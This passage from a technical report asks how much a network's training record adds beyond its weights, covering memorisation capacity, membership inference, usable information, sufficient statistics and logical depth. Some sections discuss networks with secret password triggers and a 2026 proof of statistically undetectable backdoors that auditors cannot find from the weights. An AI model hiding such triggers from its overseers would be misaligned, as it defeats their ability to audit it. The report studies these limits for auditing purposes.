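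Sober and Steel connect this with Darwin's remark that useful adaptations are poor evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins because fins help with swimming. I think the same reasoning applies to networks. A model trained on almost any large collection of web text will learn that Paris is the capital of France, so this knowledge is little evidence of which texts it was trained on. If a model gives one random string of digits a much higher probability than all others, that string was very probably in its training data.

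### How much the weights hold about their data

Achille and Soatto measure the information that weights contain about a dataset, which training can raise or lower. It is zero if the weights are pure noise and large if they memorise the data. They trained image classifiers on pictures with ten possible labels. When the labels were completely random, the network could only memorise them, and the estimated information in its weights grew by about 3 nats (4.3 bits) per picture. This is of the same order as the 2.3 nats in a random choice among ten labels. With the real labels, the information needed to fit the data levelled off as the dataset grew, because the network could learn the general pattern and ignore much of the rest. These estimates are upper bounds that assume a particular kind of noise in the weights. In their later work with Paolini, the amount also depends on a choice of code,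 so the absolute numbers matter less than the comparison.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. The number of bits memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other methods give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites 2 bits per weight when each fact appears 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appears 100 times, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 for random labels.

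For large models these differences hardly matter. Morris and his coauthors mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold one bit for every 520 tokens. Even if all 32 bits of every weight stored data, it could hold only one bit for every 59 tokens, far too little to reconstruct most of the text.

The weights can still hold information about the data as a whole. *WARP* (2026) estimates the shares of different subject areas in a model's training data from its weights, with an average error of 0.046 for the language model BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, so the GPT-2 estimate is only rough. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six stages and found that its average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line in training order. So the weights can retain at least some information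 about training order even when the order file is gone.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to recover fine-tuning data from a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Their method searches a large collection of text for passages whose gradients add up to roughly the observed change in the weights. For a model that sorts news articles into four classes, they searched Wikipedia. A new model trained on the passages they selected reached 80% accuracy, against 65% for random passages and 88% for the real data. The selected passages were therefore useful substitutes for the news articles the original model was trained on, but not the articles themselves. In a second test, on web documents, the selected passages shared no more vocabulary with the real data than random ones did.

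### Whether a particular text was in the training data

Whether a model was trained on a given document is a yes-or-no question, so limited capacity alone does not rule out answering it from the weights. Fifteen trillion tokens make 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 8 billion weights could in principle hold one bit for each document. In practice, the usual test, membership inference, checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues predict that this test does no better than chance on the average text once a model has been trained on about 100 tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight model was trained on nearly 1,900 per weight. Their formula's predictions were usually close when they checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

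Such attacks have also done poorly in direct tests. The usual score is the probability that an attack ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts that the Pythia language models had already been trained on with texts scheduled for later in training, and none of the attacks did significantly better than 0.5 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested a more powerful attack, which trains many comparison models. It scored below 0.7 at every model size when the models were trained on their data only once. These scores are averages, so a model may still have memorised some texts. Better attacks might also find traces that the present ones miss.

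Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that even a successful attack on ordinary text would not convince a judge. The judge would need to know how often the attack wrongly flags a model that was not trained on the text, which would mean retraining the large model without that text. Texts written after the model was trained are a poor substitute because they differ in subject and style.

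Random strings avoid this problem. Suppose a publisher puts a random nine-digit number in an article and later ranks all one billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model's training did not depend on the number, the chance that the publisher's number comes first is at most one in a billion. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept watermarks and long verbatim passages as evidence.

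If two different training histories lead to the same weights, no analysis of the weights alone can show which one happened. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that such cases exist for ordinary training in small batches, so a developer could present a false history that leaves out a text and still accounts for the weights. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) replies that batches suitable for this are extremely rare in natural data, and that statistical tests could show the claimed batches look odd. Such tests need the claimed batches as well as the weights.

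### Other models from the same developer

Two models from one developer often share data, code and working habits. Given the first model's weights, this shared history adds no information about the first model's outputs, but it can still add information about the second model. In the XOR example, suppose the developer also trains a second model to output the first bit alone. Given only the first model's state, the second model's output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a log of the first bit determines it. Marin's outdated bundle of mathematics texts would have exposed any later model trained on that copy to the same test questions. A person who knew about the bundle could predict this far more easily than one who had only the first model's weights.

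Related models can also be evidence about their shared past. Sober and Steel point out that an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with only two. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which compares events along a single chain. Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of one base model, and together they may provide more evidence about its training than any one of them alone. But if the base model's weights are available, its descendants add no information about its past for an observer with unlimited computation, provided that the fine-tuning choices depended on that past only through those weights.

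## What an observer with limited computation can use

Suppose a network misbehaves when given a secret password, and a log names that password. By the ordinary measure of information, the log adds nothing for someone who already has the weights, because the weights determine which input triggers the misbehavior. The log would still help a tester who has to find the password by trial. Quantifying that help requires a measure that depends on what the tester can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes one, called predictive V-information.

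### Scoring a limited predictor

In this theory, a predictor takes a piece of information x and returns a probability for every possible answer y. Its score is the log loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and seven bits if it was 1/128.

The letter V stands for the predictive family, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. It could contain all linear formulas, all neural networks of a certain size, or all programs that finish within an hour. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that the predictors f in the family can achieve:

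Entᵥ(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V

Entᵥ(Y) is the lowest average loss when the predictors get an empty input instead of x. The usable information that X gives about Y is the drop from one to the other:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Entᵥ(Y) − Entᵥ(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues impose one condition on the family. If a predictor in it can return certain probabilities, the family must also contain a predictor that returns those probabilities whatever the input, so an observer can always ignore the information. Without this rule, information could have negative value. Suppose someone guessing a fair coin flip hears a rumour about the result and has to put 90% on whatever it claims. If rumours are right half the time, the listener's average loss is 1.74 bits, against 1 bit for a person who heard nothing and said 50–50, so the rumour's value is −0.74 bits. Under the rule, the listener can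 still say 50–50, and the rumour's value is zero. Many machine-learning models satisfy the rule, because setting the weights on an input to zero makes the model ignore it.

The coin also shows how V-entropy relates to the ordinary entropy of the previous section. A predictor's average loss equals the ordinary entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, here 1 + 0.74 bits. The penalty is zero only when the probabilities are right. The unrestricted family contains every possible predictor, including the one with the right probabilities, so its V-entropy is the ordinary entropy and its V-information is the ordinary mutual information.

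A smaller family can do no better. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the difference Entᵥ(Y | X) − Ent(Y | X) the V-entropy gap. This gap is the uncertainty that comes from the observer's limits and would vanish with enough computation.

### How computation creates usable information

Encrypted messages are the standard example. In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but decrypting it takes either a secret key or an enormous amount of computation. An observer with unlimited computation can recover the original message from the encrypted one and vice versa, so both give the same mutual information about, for example, the message's topic. For a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the original gives a lot of usable information about the topic and the encrypted message gives almost none. Decryption therefore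 increases usable information, even though, by the data processing inequality, no computation can increase mutual information.

Usable information also depends on direction, unlike ordinary mutual information, which is the same both ways. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. An observer with limited computation can get a great deal of usable information about the output of such a function from its input, but very little about the input from the output.

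For the network with the password, the training data are like the plain text and the weights are like the encrypted message. A tool that extracted the password from the weights would, in effect, decrypt the message. It would add no information beyond what the weights already determine, but it would make the log redundant for anyone who could run it.

### Usable information beyond the weights

An observer who already has the weights W wants to know how much the training record R adds. Xu and colleagues define usable information for a single source, and Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend it to several. In their version a predictor has a slot for each source, and a slot whose source is unavailable holds a fixed placeholder such as a row of zeros. The extra usable information is then

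Iᵥ(R → Y | W) = Entᵥ(Y | W) − Entᵥ(Y | W, R)

If the family can ignore any combination of its sources, this quantity is never negative.

Hewitt and colleagues needed the conditional form to study language models. Researchers often train a probe, a small predictor of some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, on the signals inside a network. They used to score a layer of the network by how much better its probe did than a probe that saw only the word. That score falls when a layer drops facts that the word alone supplies. The conditional method gives both probes the word and only one of them the layer's signals. In the language model ELMo, the old score for parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer to 0.16 at the second, while the conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. So about half of the apparent loss at the second layer was information that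 the word already supplied.

The same equation can say when a training record is redundant for a limited observer. Bounded screening off holds, for a class of observers V and a question Y, when

Iᵥ(R → Y | W) = 0

In words, the best predictor in the class given both the weights and the record does no better on average than the best one given only the weights. The name and the application to training records are original to this report.

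*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses a closely related condition to compare the internal signals of two networks. It starts with ordinary screening off, where one network's signals make the other's redundant for predicting an answer. It then replaces mutual information with usable information for a limited family, which gives an equation of the same form as the one above. The paper's condition must hold in both directions because it tests whether two sets of signals are equivalent, whereas bounded screening off requires only that the weights make the record redundant. The paper also finds that signals that look different to a rigid observer may be identical to a more flexible one. The value of a record also depends on the observer.

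When the family of predictors is unrestricted, usable information equals mutual information. The previous section's result then implies that bounded screening off holds for every question about a finished network's outputs. It also holds for a continuing run if the complete training state replaces W. It can still fail for questions about the past, as the XOR example showed.

When the predictive family V is restricted, Entᵥ(Y | W) can be above zero even though the weights W determine Y. The V-entropy gap is then all of Entᵥ(Y | W), and the value of the training record is the amount by which it reduces that gap.

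### One input in 128

Suppose a network outputs "yes" for one of 128 possible inputs and "no" for the rest. The training log records which input gets "yes". Before anyone looks at the network or the log, all 128 inputs are equally likely to be that one, so the uncertainty is log₂ 128 = 7 bits.

An observer has the weights but can use them only by running the network, on at most 16 inputs. The chance that the special input is among those 16 is 16/128, or 12.5%, and in that case no uncertainty remains. Otherwise the observer has seen 16 answers of "no" and faces 112 untested inputs, all equally likely. The average uncertainty is therefore

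Entᵥ(Y | W) = (16/128) × 0 + (112/128) × log₂ 112 = 0.875 × 6.81 = 5.96 bits

No predictor with this budget does better. Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer before the "yes" is "no". After 16 "no" answers, assigning unequal probabilities to the remaining inputs gives a higher average loss than assigning equal ones. With the log, the observer knows the input, so the log line removes 5.96 bits of uncertainty.

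With a budget of k runs, the uncertainty left is ((128 − k)/128) × log₂(128 − k):

| Runs allowed | Chance of hitting the special input | Uncertainty left, which is also the value of the log line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.00 bits |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.96 bits |
| 64 | 50% | 3.00 bits |
| 112 | 87.5% | 0.50 bits |
| 126 | 98.4% | 0.02 bits |
| 127 | 99.2% | 0 bits |

An observer with 127 runs either finds the special input or knows by elimination that it is the one it has not tried. The log therefore does not help this observer, and bounded screening off holds.

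A less specific log can remove more bits of uncertainty than it contains. Suppose a one-bit log records only whether the special input is among the first 64 or the last 64. An observer with this log and the usual 16 runs searches 64 inputs instead of 128, and the average remaining uncertainty is (48/64) × log₂ 48, or 4.19 bits. The log has removed 1.77 bits, because it also made each run more likely to succeed. By contrast, under ordinary mutual information, a one-bit message can never remove more than one bit on average.

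This example also shows why the log's contribution should be measured conditional on the network. The one-bit log by itself removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and the network with 16 runs removes 1.04 bits by itself. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −0.04, which would wrongly suggest that the log adds nothing.

If the inputs are 80 bits long, there are 2⁸⁰ of them, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. An observer who runs the network a million times a second for a year tests one input in 38 billion, which lowers the uncertainty from 80 bits by about two billionths of a bit on average. Testing half the inputs would still leave 39.5 bits on average, and testing all of them at this speed would take 38 billion years. The log line needs only ten bytes to name the input, and reading it removes practically all 80 bits of uncertainty.

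Both calculations assume that the observer can only run the network. An observer who could read the special input directly from the first layer's weights would not need to run it, and would gain nothing from the log even with 80-bit inputs. However, cryptographers have built some networks for which, under standard assumptions, no practical shortcut of this kind exists.

### Reasoners who do not know all the consequences of what they know

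Probability theorists encountered the gap between what a person's information implies and what the person can work out long before anyone asked about neural networks. In the theory of personal probability, a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. These laws give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the person knows, so the theory assumes that a rational person knows all the consequences. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience.

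The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, described this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). If you have to bet on a remote digit of π, the theory requires you to compute the digit first, because the definition of π determines it. This holds even if the computation costs more than you could win.

The philosopher Ian Hacking answered him the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. He dropped the assumption that people know the consequences of what they know. Someone may know one fact, know that it implies a second, and still not know the second because he never put the two together. Hacking therefore counted a proposition as possible for a person if that person doesn't know it to be false, even if logic rules it out. On this view, a bettor who hasn't done the calculation can reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability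 of 1/10, and he learns from doing the calculation much as he would from an experiment.

The observer with 16 runs is in the same position as the bettor. After 16 answers of "no", this observer gives each of the 112 remaining inputs a probability of 1/112, although the weights already rule out 111 of them. V-information adds a way to specify how much computation an observer can do and to measure, in bits, how much worse the observer's predictions are because of that limit.

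In the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, comes close to the question about weights and records. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they only assert it, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both then give complete technical arguments that are equally good and check out, the geologist's fame should hardly matter any more. The reason is that truth affects expert opinion mostly through the arguments:

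P(truth | argument, expert opinion) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky says an argument screens off the expert's opinion only if the listener knows enough to follow it. To anyone else the argument is just "impressive noises", and the speaker's reputation is still useful evidence. Similarly, a network's weights make the log redundant for an observer with 127 runs but not for one with 16.

He also gives reasons why authority keeps a little weight even with a competent listener. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. The listener can't recover missing counterevidence by thinking harder, just as an observer can't with only partial measurements of a network. Lacking the expert's intuitions is closer to a limit on computation, because the listener has all the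 information needed but can't process it as well.

### How the answer depends on the class, the budget and the data

A claim of bounded screening off means little until someone states the class of observers. In work on fairness, for example, some engineers process personal data so that a program can no longer tell a person's race or gender from it. They usually train the processing step against an opponent, a second program that tries to guess the attribute. Xu and colleagues tested such methods on three datasets. The processed data usually hid the attribute well from the kind of opponent used in training, but other kinds of neural network could often extract more. Similarly, showing that the training record adds nothing for simple probes would not show that it adds nothing for a tester with better tools.

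A larger budget can also make the record more valuable. If the log line in the 128-input example were encrypted, an observer who could not decrypt it would gain nothing from it. A somewhat stronger observer who could decrypt it, but could run only 16 inputs, would gain 5.96 bits. The gain would return to zero only for an observer who could search all the inputs.

Reading takes effort as well. Suppose an observer with 16 runs has time to read a tenth of a long log and does not know where the relevant line is. The observer has a 10% chance of finding it, so the log provides only about 0.6 bits on average. A description of the class of observers therefore has to include how much of the record they can search.

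V-information describes the best predictor in a class, which may be better than the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) compares two systems whose inputs carry the same one bit of V-information about the right answer, yet one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. A tester who has the training log but never reads it is like the second system, because the information is available but goes unused.

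Outside small examples nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so researchers estimate them. They train one predictor with the extra source and one without it, and compare their losses on examples that neither has seen. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler estimate, which takes the lowest average loss on a sample of N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

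4 × (a term for the richness of the family) + 2B × √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

B is an upper limit on the log loss. If B is 7 bits and we want 95% confidence, the second part alone is about 1.2 bits with 1,000 examples and falls to 0.1 bits with about 145,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual errors are often much smaller, but a richer family always makes the guarantee weaker.

For a question about networks in general, each training run, with its final weights and its record, is one example, and few people can produce thousands of them. Hofmann and Mäder compared predictions from training history with predictions from the current state. They had six histories to test on and calculated that they would need between 195 and 276 to detect a 10% improvement reliably.

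Because of sampling error, an estimate will also almost never be exactly zero, even when the true value is. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024), which uses conditional V-information to look for flaws in datasets, therefore treats anything below 0.01 bits as zero. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, the full text gave 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words alone gave 0.563. The difference is 0.086 bits, so the words are sufficient at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.01. Testing whether a training record is redundant also requires choosing a tolerance, which should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For a network with one dangerous input among 2⁸⁰, a difference in average loss far below 0.01 bits could still matter.

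## Proofs that a complete summary can be harder to use than the full record

In the 128-input example, the log helps an observer who is limited to 16 runs, but an observer with a better method might read the answer directly from the weights. Proving that a complete summary is hard to use means ruling out every efficient method. Statisticians and computer scientists have done this for a simpler kind of summary, the sufficient statistic. In 2026 three cryptographers proved a related result for a restricted class of neural networks.

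### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any quantity calculated from data, such as an average. In 1922, Ronald Fisher defined a sufficient statistic as one for which no other statistic from the same sample gives any further information about the unknown parameter (quoted in Vu, 2018, *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency*).

Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times and gets 612 heads. Whatever the coin's bias, every order of 612 heads and 388 tails is equally likely. The order therefore gives no information about the bias, and the number 612 is sufficient. *Generative Modeling* (2025) states the condition in terms of beliefs. Whatever one believed about the parameter θ beforehand, the statistic T(X) must lead to the same conclusion as the whole dataset X:

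P(θ | X) = P(θ | T(X))

In Reichenbach's terms, a sufficient statistic screens off the rest of the data from the parameter. By the data processing inequality, no summary of the data can contain more information about the parameter than the data do. *AI in a vat* (2025) explains that a sufficient summary contains just as much.

### Shops that avoid opening on the same day

Montanari (2014), in *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics*, proved that keeping only the sufficient statistic and discarding the data can turn an easy problem into an intractable one.

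His model has p variables, each either 0 or 1. As an illustration, let them be shops in a town that are closed (0) or open (1) on a given day. Streets connect some pairs of shops, and neighbours compete, so they tend to open on different days. We know the street map and the strength of this effect, and want to estimate each shop's own tendency to open, θᵢ. The probability of a pattern x of open and closed shops is

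P(x) = h(x) · e^(θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ) / Z(θ)

h(x) contains a factor w for every pair of neighbours in which one is open and the other closed. Z(θ), the partition function, is the sum of the numerator over all 2ᵖ patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A set of distributions of this form is an exponential family. This particular one is known in physics as the antiferromagnetic Ising model, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point in opposite directions.

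Now take n days and multiply their probabilities together:

h(x⁽¹⁾) · … · h(x⁽ⁿ⁾) · e^(n(θ₁T₁ + … + θₚTₚ)) / Z(θ)ⁿ

Tᵢ is the share of days on which shop i was open. The data appear alongside the unknown tendencies only in the exponent, as these shares, so the p shares are a sufficient statistic. Given the shares, the log of which shops were open together provides no more information about the tendencies.

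With two shops one can check everything by hand. Let w = 4, let shop 1 have a tendency that doubles its odds of opening (e^θ₁ = 2), and let shop 2 have none (e^θ₂ = 1). Over 1,500 days, the expected numbers are:

| Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Weight | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | 1 | 100 |
| Open | Closed | 4 × 2 = 8 | 800 |
| Closed | Open | 4 | 400 |
| Open | Open | 2 | 200 |

Shop 1 is open on 1,000 days and shop 2 on 600. Shop 2 is open only 40% of the time because shop 1, its competitor, opens so often. Without shop 1's tendency to open, shop 2 would be open half the time. Each shop's share of open days depends on its own tendency to open and on the effects of its neighbours, and of their neighbours in turn.

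The full log makes it easy to separate these. On the 900 days when shop 2 was closed, shop 1 was open on 800 and closed on 100, a ratio of 8. Dividing by the factor of 4 due to competition leaves 2, which is exactly e^θ₁. In a larger town, one takes the same ratio over the days when all k neighbours of a shop were closed and divides it by wᵏ. The work grows only in proportion to the number of shops and the number of days. The number of days needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of shops, though it rises steeply if some tendencies are very strong. Montanari takes the method from Abbeel, Koller and Ng. In *Learning Factor Graphs in Polynomial Time & Sample Complexity* (2006), they noticed that counts over small groups of neighbouring variables give the same answer as probabilities over all the variables, which nobody could estimate from a reasonable amount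 of data.

Someone with only the shares, 1,000/1,500 and 600/1,500, can still recover both tendencies by solving two equations that involve the four weights. With 100 shops, the equations involve sums of 2¹⁰⁰ weights, about 10³⁰. Some methods avoid such sums for some street maps, but Montanari wanted to know whether any method works in general.

### Rebuilding the data from the summary

The textbook proof that a sufficient statistic loses no information about θ shows how to use only the statistic to match any method that estimates θ from the full data. One draws an artificial dataset at random from all those with the same statistic, then applies the method to it. Sufficiency means that this draw doesn't require knowing θ. The artificial data have the same distribution as the real data, so the estimate is as good on average.

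For the coin, this is easy, since one can write down 612 heads and 388 tails and shuffle them. For the shops, one would have to generate an artificial log that gives every shop the right total, with each possible log appearing with a probability proportional to the product of its h values. Montanari notes that for some choices of h nobody can do this in polynomial time, even approximately, unless RP = NP. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions one can check in polynomial time, and RP is the class that one can solve in polynomial time with the help of random choices. Nearly all computer scientists believe that the two differ, since otherwise many problems that have resisted decades of effort would have fast solutions.

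This shows only that the textbook recipe fails. Somebody might still find a different way to get from the shares to the tendencies.

### Why no other method works either

Montanari's main theorem closes this gap by an indirect route. He supposes that an efficient estimator exists, one that takes any list of shares τ and returns tendencies that would produce them, to any accuracy one asks for. He then uses it to approximate the partition function at θ = 0, where Z is simply the sum of h(x) over all patterns. The link is a function that he calls the free energy:

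F(τ) = the lowest value, over all θ, of log Z(θ) − (τ₁θ₁ + … + τₚθₚ)

F(τ) has a single maximum, equal to log Z(0), and its slope in direction i is −θᵢ, where θ are the tendencies that produce the shares τ. The assumed estimator returns θ, and so gives the slope of F at any τ. An algorithm can follow the slope upward until it is nearly zero, which brings it close to the maximum. To find the value of F there, the algorithm starts where every shop is almost always closed, since F is almost known at that point, and uses the slopes to add up the changes in F along a straight path to the maximum. Both stages take a polynomial number of steps. The argument needs technical conditions that keep the shares away from 0 and 1 at θ = 0, ensure that the data vary enough, and limit how widely h varies.

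An efficient estimator from the shares would therefore give an efficient approximation of Z(0). But Allan Sly and Nike Sun had proved in 2012 that, unless RP = NP, no such approximation exists for certain networks, even if one tolerates an error factor that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In these networks every shop has the same number of neighbours k, at least three, and competition is strong enough that w exceeds k/(k − 2). With three neighbours w has to be above 3, so the example's value of 4 would be enough. Montanari checked that these networks meet his conditions, so no polynomial-time estimator from the sufficient statistic is consistent for them, unless RP = NP. A consistent estimator approaches the truth as the data grow. Counting days with closed neighbours is both consistent and fast on the same networks, but it needs the full log.

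More data would not help, because the theorem does not depend on the number of days. Even someone who knew the exact long-run shares could not efficiently compute the tendencies from them. The difficulty remains for someone who has the log but uses only the shares. The traditional way to fit such a model, which adjusts θ step by step until the observed data are as probable as possible, uses only the shares, so in general it cannot run in polynomial time either.

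Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014), in *Hardness of parameter estimation in graphical models*, independently proved much the same result, starting from a different model whose partition function is hard to approximate. Two proofs thus support the conclusion, but it concerns the worst case, meaning that no efficient method can succeed on every network in the class and every list of shares. Particular networks may still be easy, and the argument does not apply to networks with competition below the threshold, because efficient approximations of Z(0) exist for them.

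### How much of the record one has to keep

Many summaries contain more than the bare sufficient statistic but less than the full log. In *Computationally sufficient statistics for Ising models*, Jayakumar, Shukla and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the strengths of the links are also unknown. The averages of single variables and of pairs then determine all the parameters, but computing the parameters from these averages is hard in general. They asked whether the computation becomes easier with averages for groups of three or more variables, which add no information in principle.

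Averages over groups of variables are enough to learn every link in the network to within an error ε, if the group size grows in proportion to γ + log(1/ε). Here γ is the network's width, an upper limit on the total strength of any one variable's links and its own tendency. For a fixed width and accuracy, the running time is polynomial in the number of variables, but it can still be long, since 100 variables have about 4.1 million groups of up to four. In a numerical example, groups several times smaller than those in the theorem were enough. Nobody yet knows the smallest size that works in general.

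### Vu's computational sufficiency

Jayakumar and colleagues call a set of averages "computationally sufficient" if one can learn the model from it efficiently. Vu, who used the term earlier, starts from a collection of procedures instead of a statistical model, and calls a reduction of the data computationally sufficient if one can calculate every procedure's result from it.

Vu's main example uses 502 votes by the 100 members of the US Senate to compute a 100 × 100 table of how often each pair of senators agreed. Three different methods of finding groups in the table gave very similar blocks, which largely matched the two parties. He proves that, for a large class of methods, one can set many entries of the table to zero without affecting what the methods can find. These are the entries for pairs that a simple clustering, at a chosen cut-off, puts in different groups. Setting them to zero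 can also make the calculation faster.

However, Vu's definition puts no limit on running time. It requires only that the result be a function of the reduction, and Montanari's shares meet that requirement for maximum likelihood estimates. One of Vu's examples is a method for fitting Ising models, and he sets aside its intractable partition function. By his definition, a finished network's weights are computationally sufficient for any collection of tests that only run the network. An observer with unlimited computation could use the weights for all these tests, but the definition doesn't settle whether an observer with limited computation could.

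### How far the comparison with weights holds

A finished network's weights resemble a sufficient statistic in one respect. Given the weights, the training record adds no information about the network's future outputs, just as the log of the shops adds none about the tendencies θ, given the shares. Montanari's theorem shows that a record can be useful in practice even when it adds no information to a complete summary. For observers limited to polynomial time, the log has usable information beyond the shares, although its conditional mutual information with θ, given the shares, is zero.

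By the same comparison, the work by Jayakumar and colleagues suggests that part of the training record, such as a few logs or checkpoints, might make the weights much easier to interpret, even though it is redundant in principle. No one has proved this for networks.

Other features of the theorem do not apply to neural networks. The shares can be calculated quickly from the log, whereas calculating the weights takes a very long time. Once the weights exist, one can find out how a model answers a question by running it for a few seconds. Someone with only the data, code and seeds would first have to repeat the training, which would take weeks or months on thousands of chips. For ordinary questions like this, the summary is far easier to use than the record. The record has an advantage only for questions that would take a great many runs of the model or a deep understanding of its weights to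 answer, such as whether a secret password exists.

In Montanari's case, the parameter θ describes the source of the data, and the shares are sufficient for it by construction. A neural network's weights are usually not sufficient for questions about the source of their data, so the training record helps answer them even with unlimited computation. Montanari's proof also depends on a known formula and on networks chosen to be hard. It shows that a complete summary can be intractable to use, but it is not evidence that the weights of any actual language model are.

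### A proof of authorship that the weights hide

The theorem in Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is closer to the question about weights because it is about neural networks. One interpretation they give it is about provenance, meaning who trained a network. For a certain class of networks, any efficient training procedure can be modified to also produce a short proof of authorship, which the trainer keeps private. Anyone who receives the proof can check it by running the network on two inputs, and a genuine proof always passes. Someone who has all the weights but not the proof cannot efficiently produce one that passes, except with a probability that falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of values in an input.

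The class of networks is narrow. The first layer has to be a table of random numbers, drawn from the bell curve, that turns the n input values into a smaller number m and stays fixed during training. The later layers may learn, but a small change in their input must never cause a very large change in their output, and a large change in their input must never cause a very small one. The inputs have to be whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of an image. An ordinary image classifier breaks the condition on later layers because it reduces its signals to a few labels, and typical language models break the condition on the first layer because they train it. Useful networks can still meet the conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on small pictures of clothing, and a simple classifier that used its outputs reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84%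 for purely linear models.

The result that nobody can forge the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no polynomial-time solution in the worst case. This assumption is unproven, but it has been studied closely because much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. Bogdanov and colleagues also improve on Montanari's theorem in one way, by ruling out efficient forgery for almost all the networks that the training procedure produces, whereas he rules out only a method that works on every network of a class.

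The modified training barely changes the distribution of the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two random processes give to any one event. Between the weights from ordinary training and those from the modified version, this distance is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. If n is a million and m is 100, the bound is about 0.03, including the logarithmic factor but ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify. An observer who sees one network, equally likely to come from either procedure, could then guess which it was with a success rate of at most about 51.5%, even with unlimited computation. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a quick test achieves an advantage of order √(m/n). Most other work on hidden properties of networks offers weaker guarantees,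 which cover only efficient tests or rest on experiments.

The bound is of little use for small networks. The clothing network turned 784 values into 256, and √(256/784) is already 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for networks of this size to future work.

### Two ways for a fact to be missing from view

A passing proof is hard to find only because the search takes too much computation. An observer with unlimited computation could try every candidate on the network, since checking each one takes only two runs, so the trainer's private file would add nothing to what that observer could learn about how the network behaves. Observers with limited computation have no practical substitute for the file, and under the lattice assumption no better method of analyzing the weights will give them one.

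As in the XOR example, even unlimited computation barely helps an observer determine whether the trainer used the modified procedure. Ordinary networks of this class almost always have passing proofs too, although nobody can find them efficiently, so an observer who found one would learn almost nothing about who trained the network.

A passing proof is therefore evidence of authorship only because real people have limited computation. If a stranger presents one, the best explanation is that the stranger made the network or got the proof from someone who did. But anyone who sees the proof can copy it, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest combining it with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to convince others that you know a secret without revealing it. A trainer who deletes the file can't do this, and is no better able than a stranger to reconstruct the file from the weights.

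## Logical depth and computational depth: how much computation separates weights from their history

Having a model's finished weights saves the work of repeating the training run. Logical depth and computational depth, two measures from the theory of computation, express how much work an object can save in this way. Both build on Kolmogorov complexity, an older measure that ignores running time.

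### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

A million zeros have a low complexity, because a program of a few hundred bits can print them. The shortest program for a million coin flips almost certainly contains the whole string, so the complexity is about a million bits. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program.

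### Logical depth

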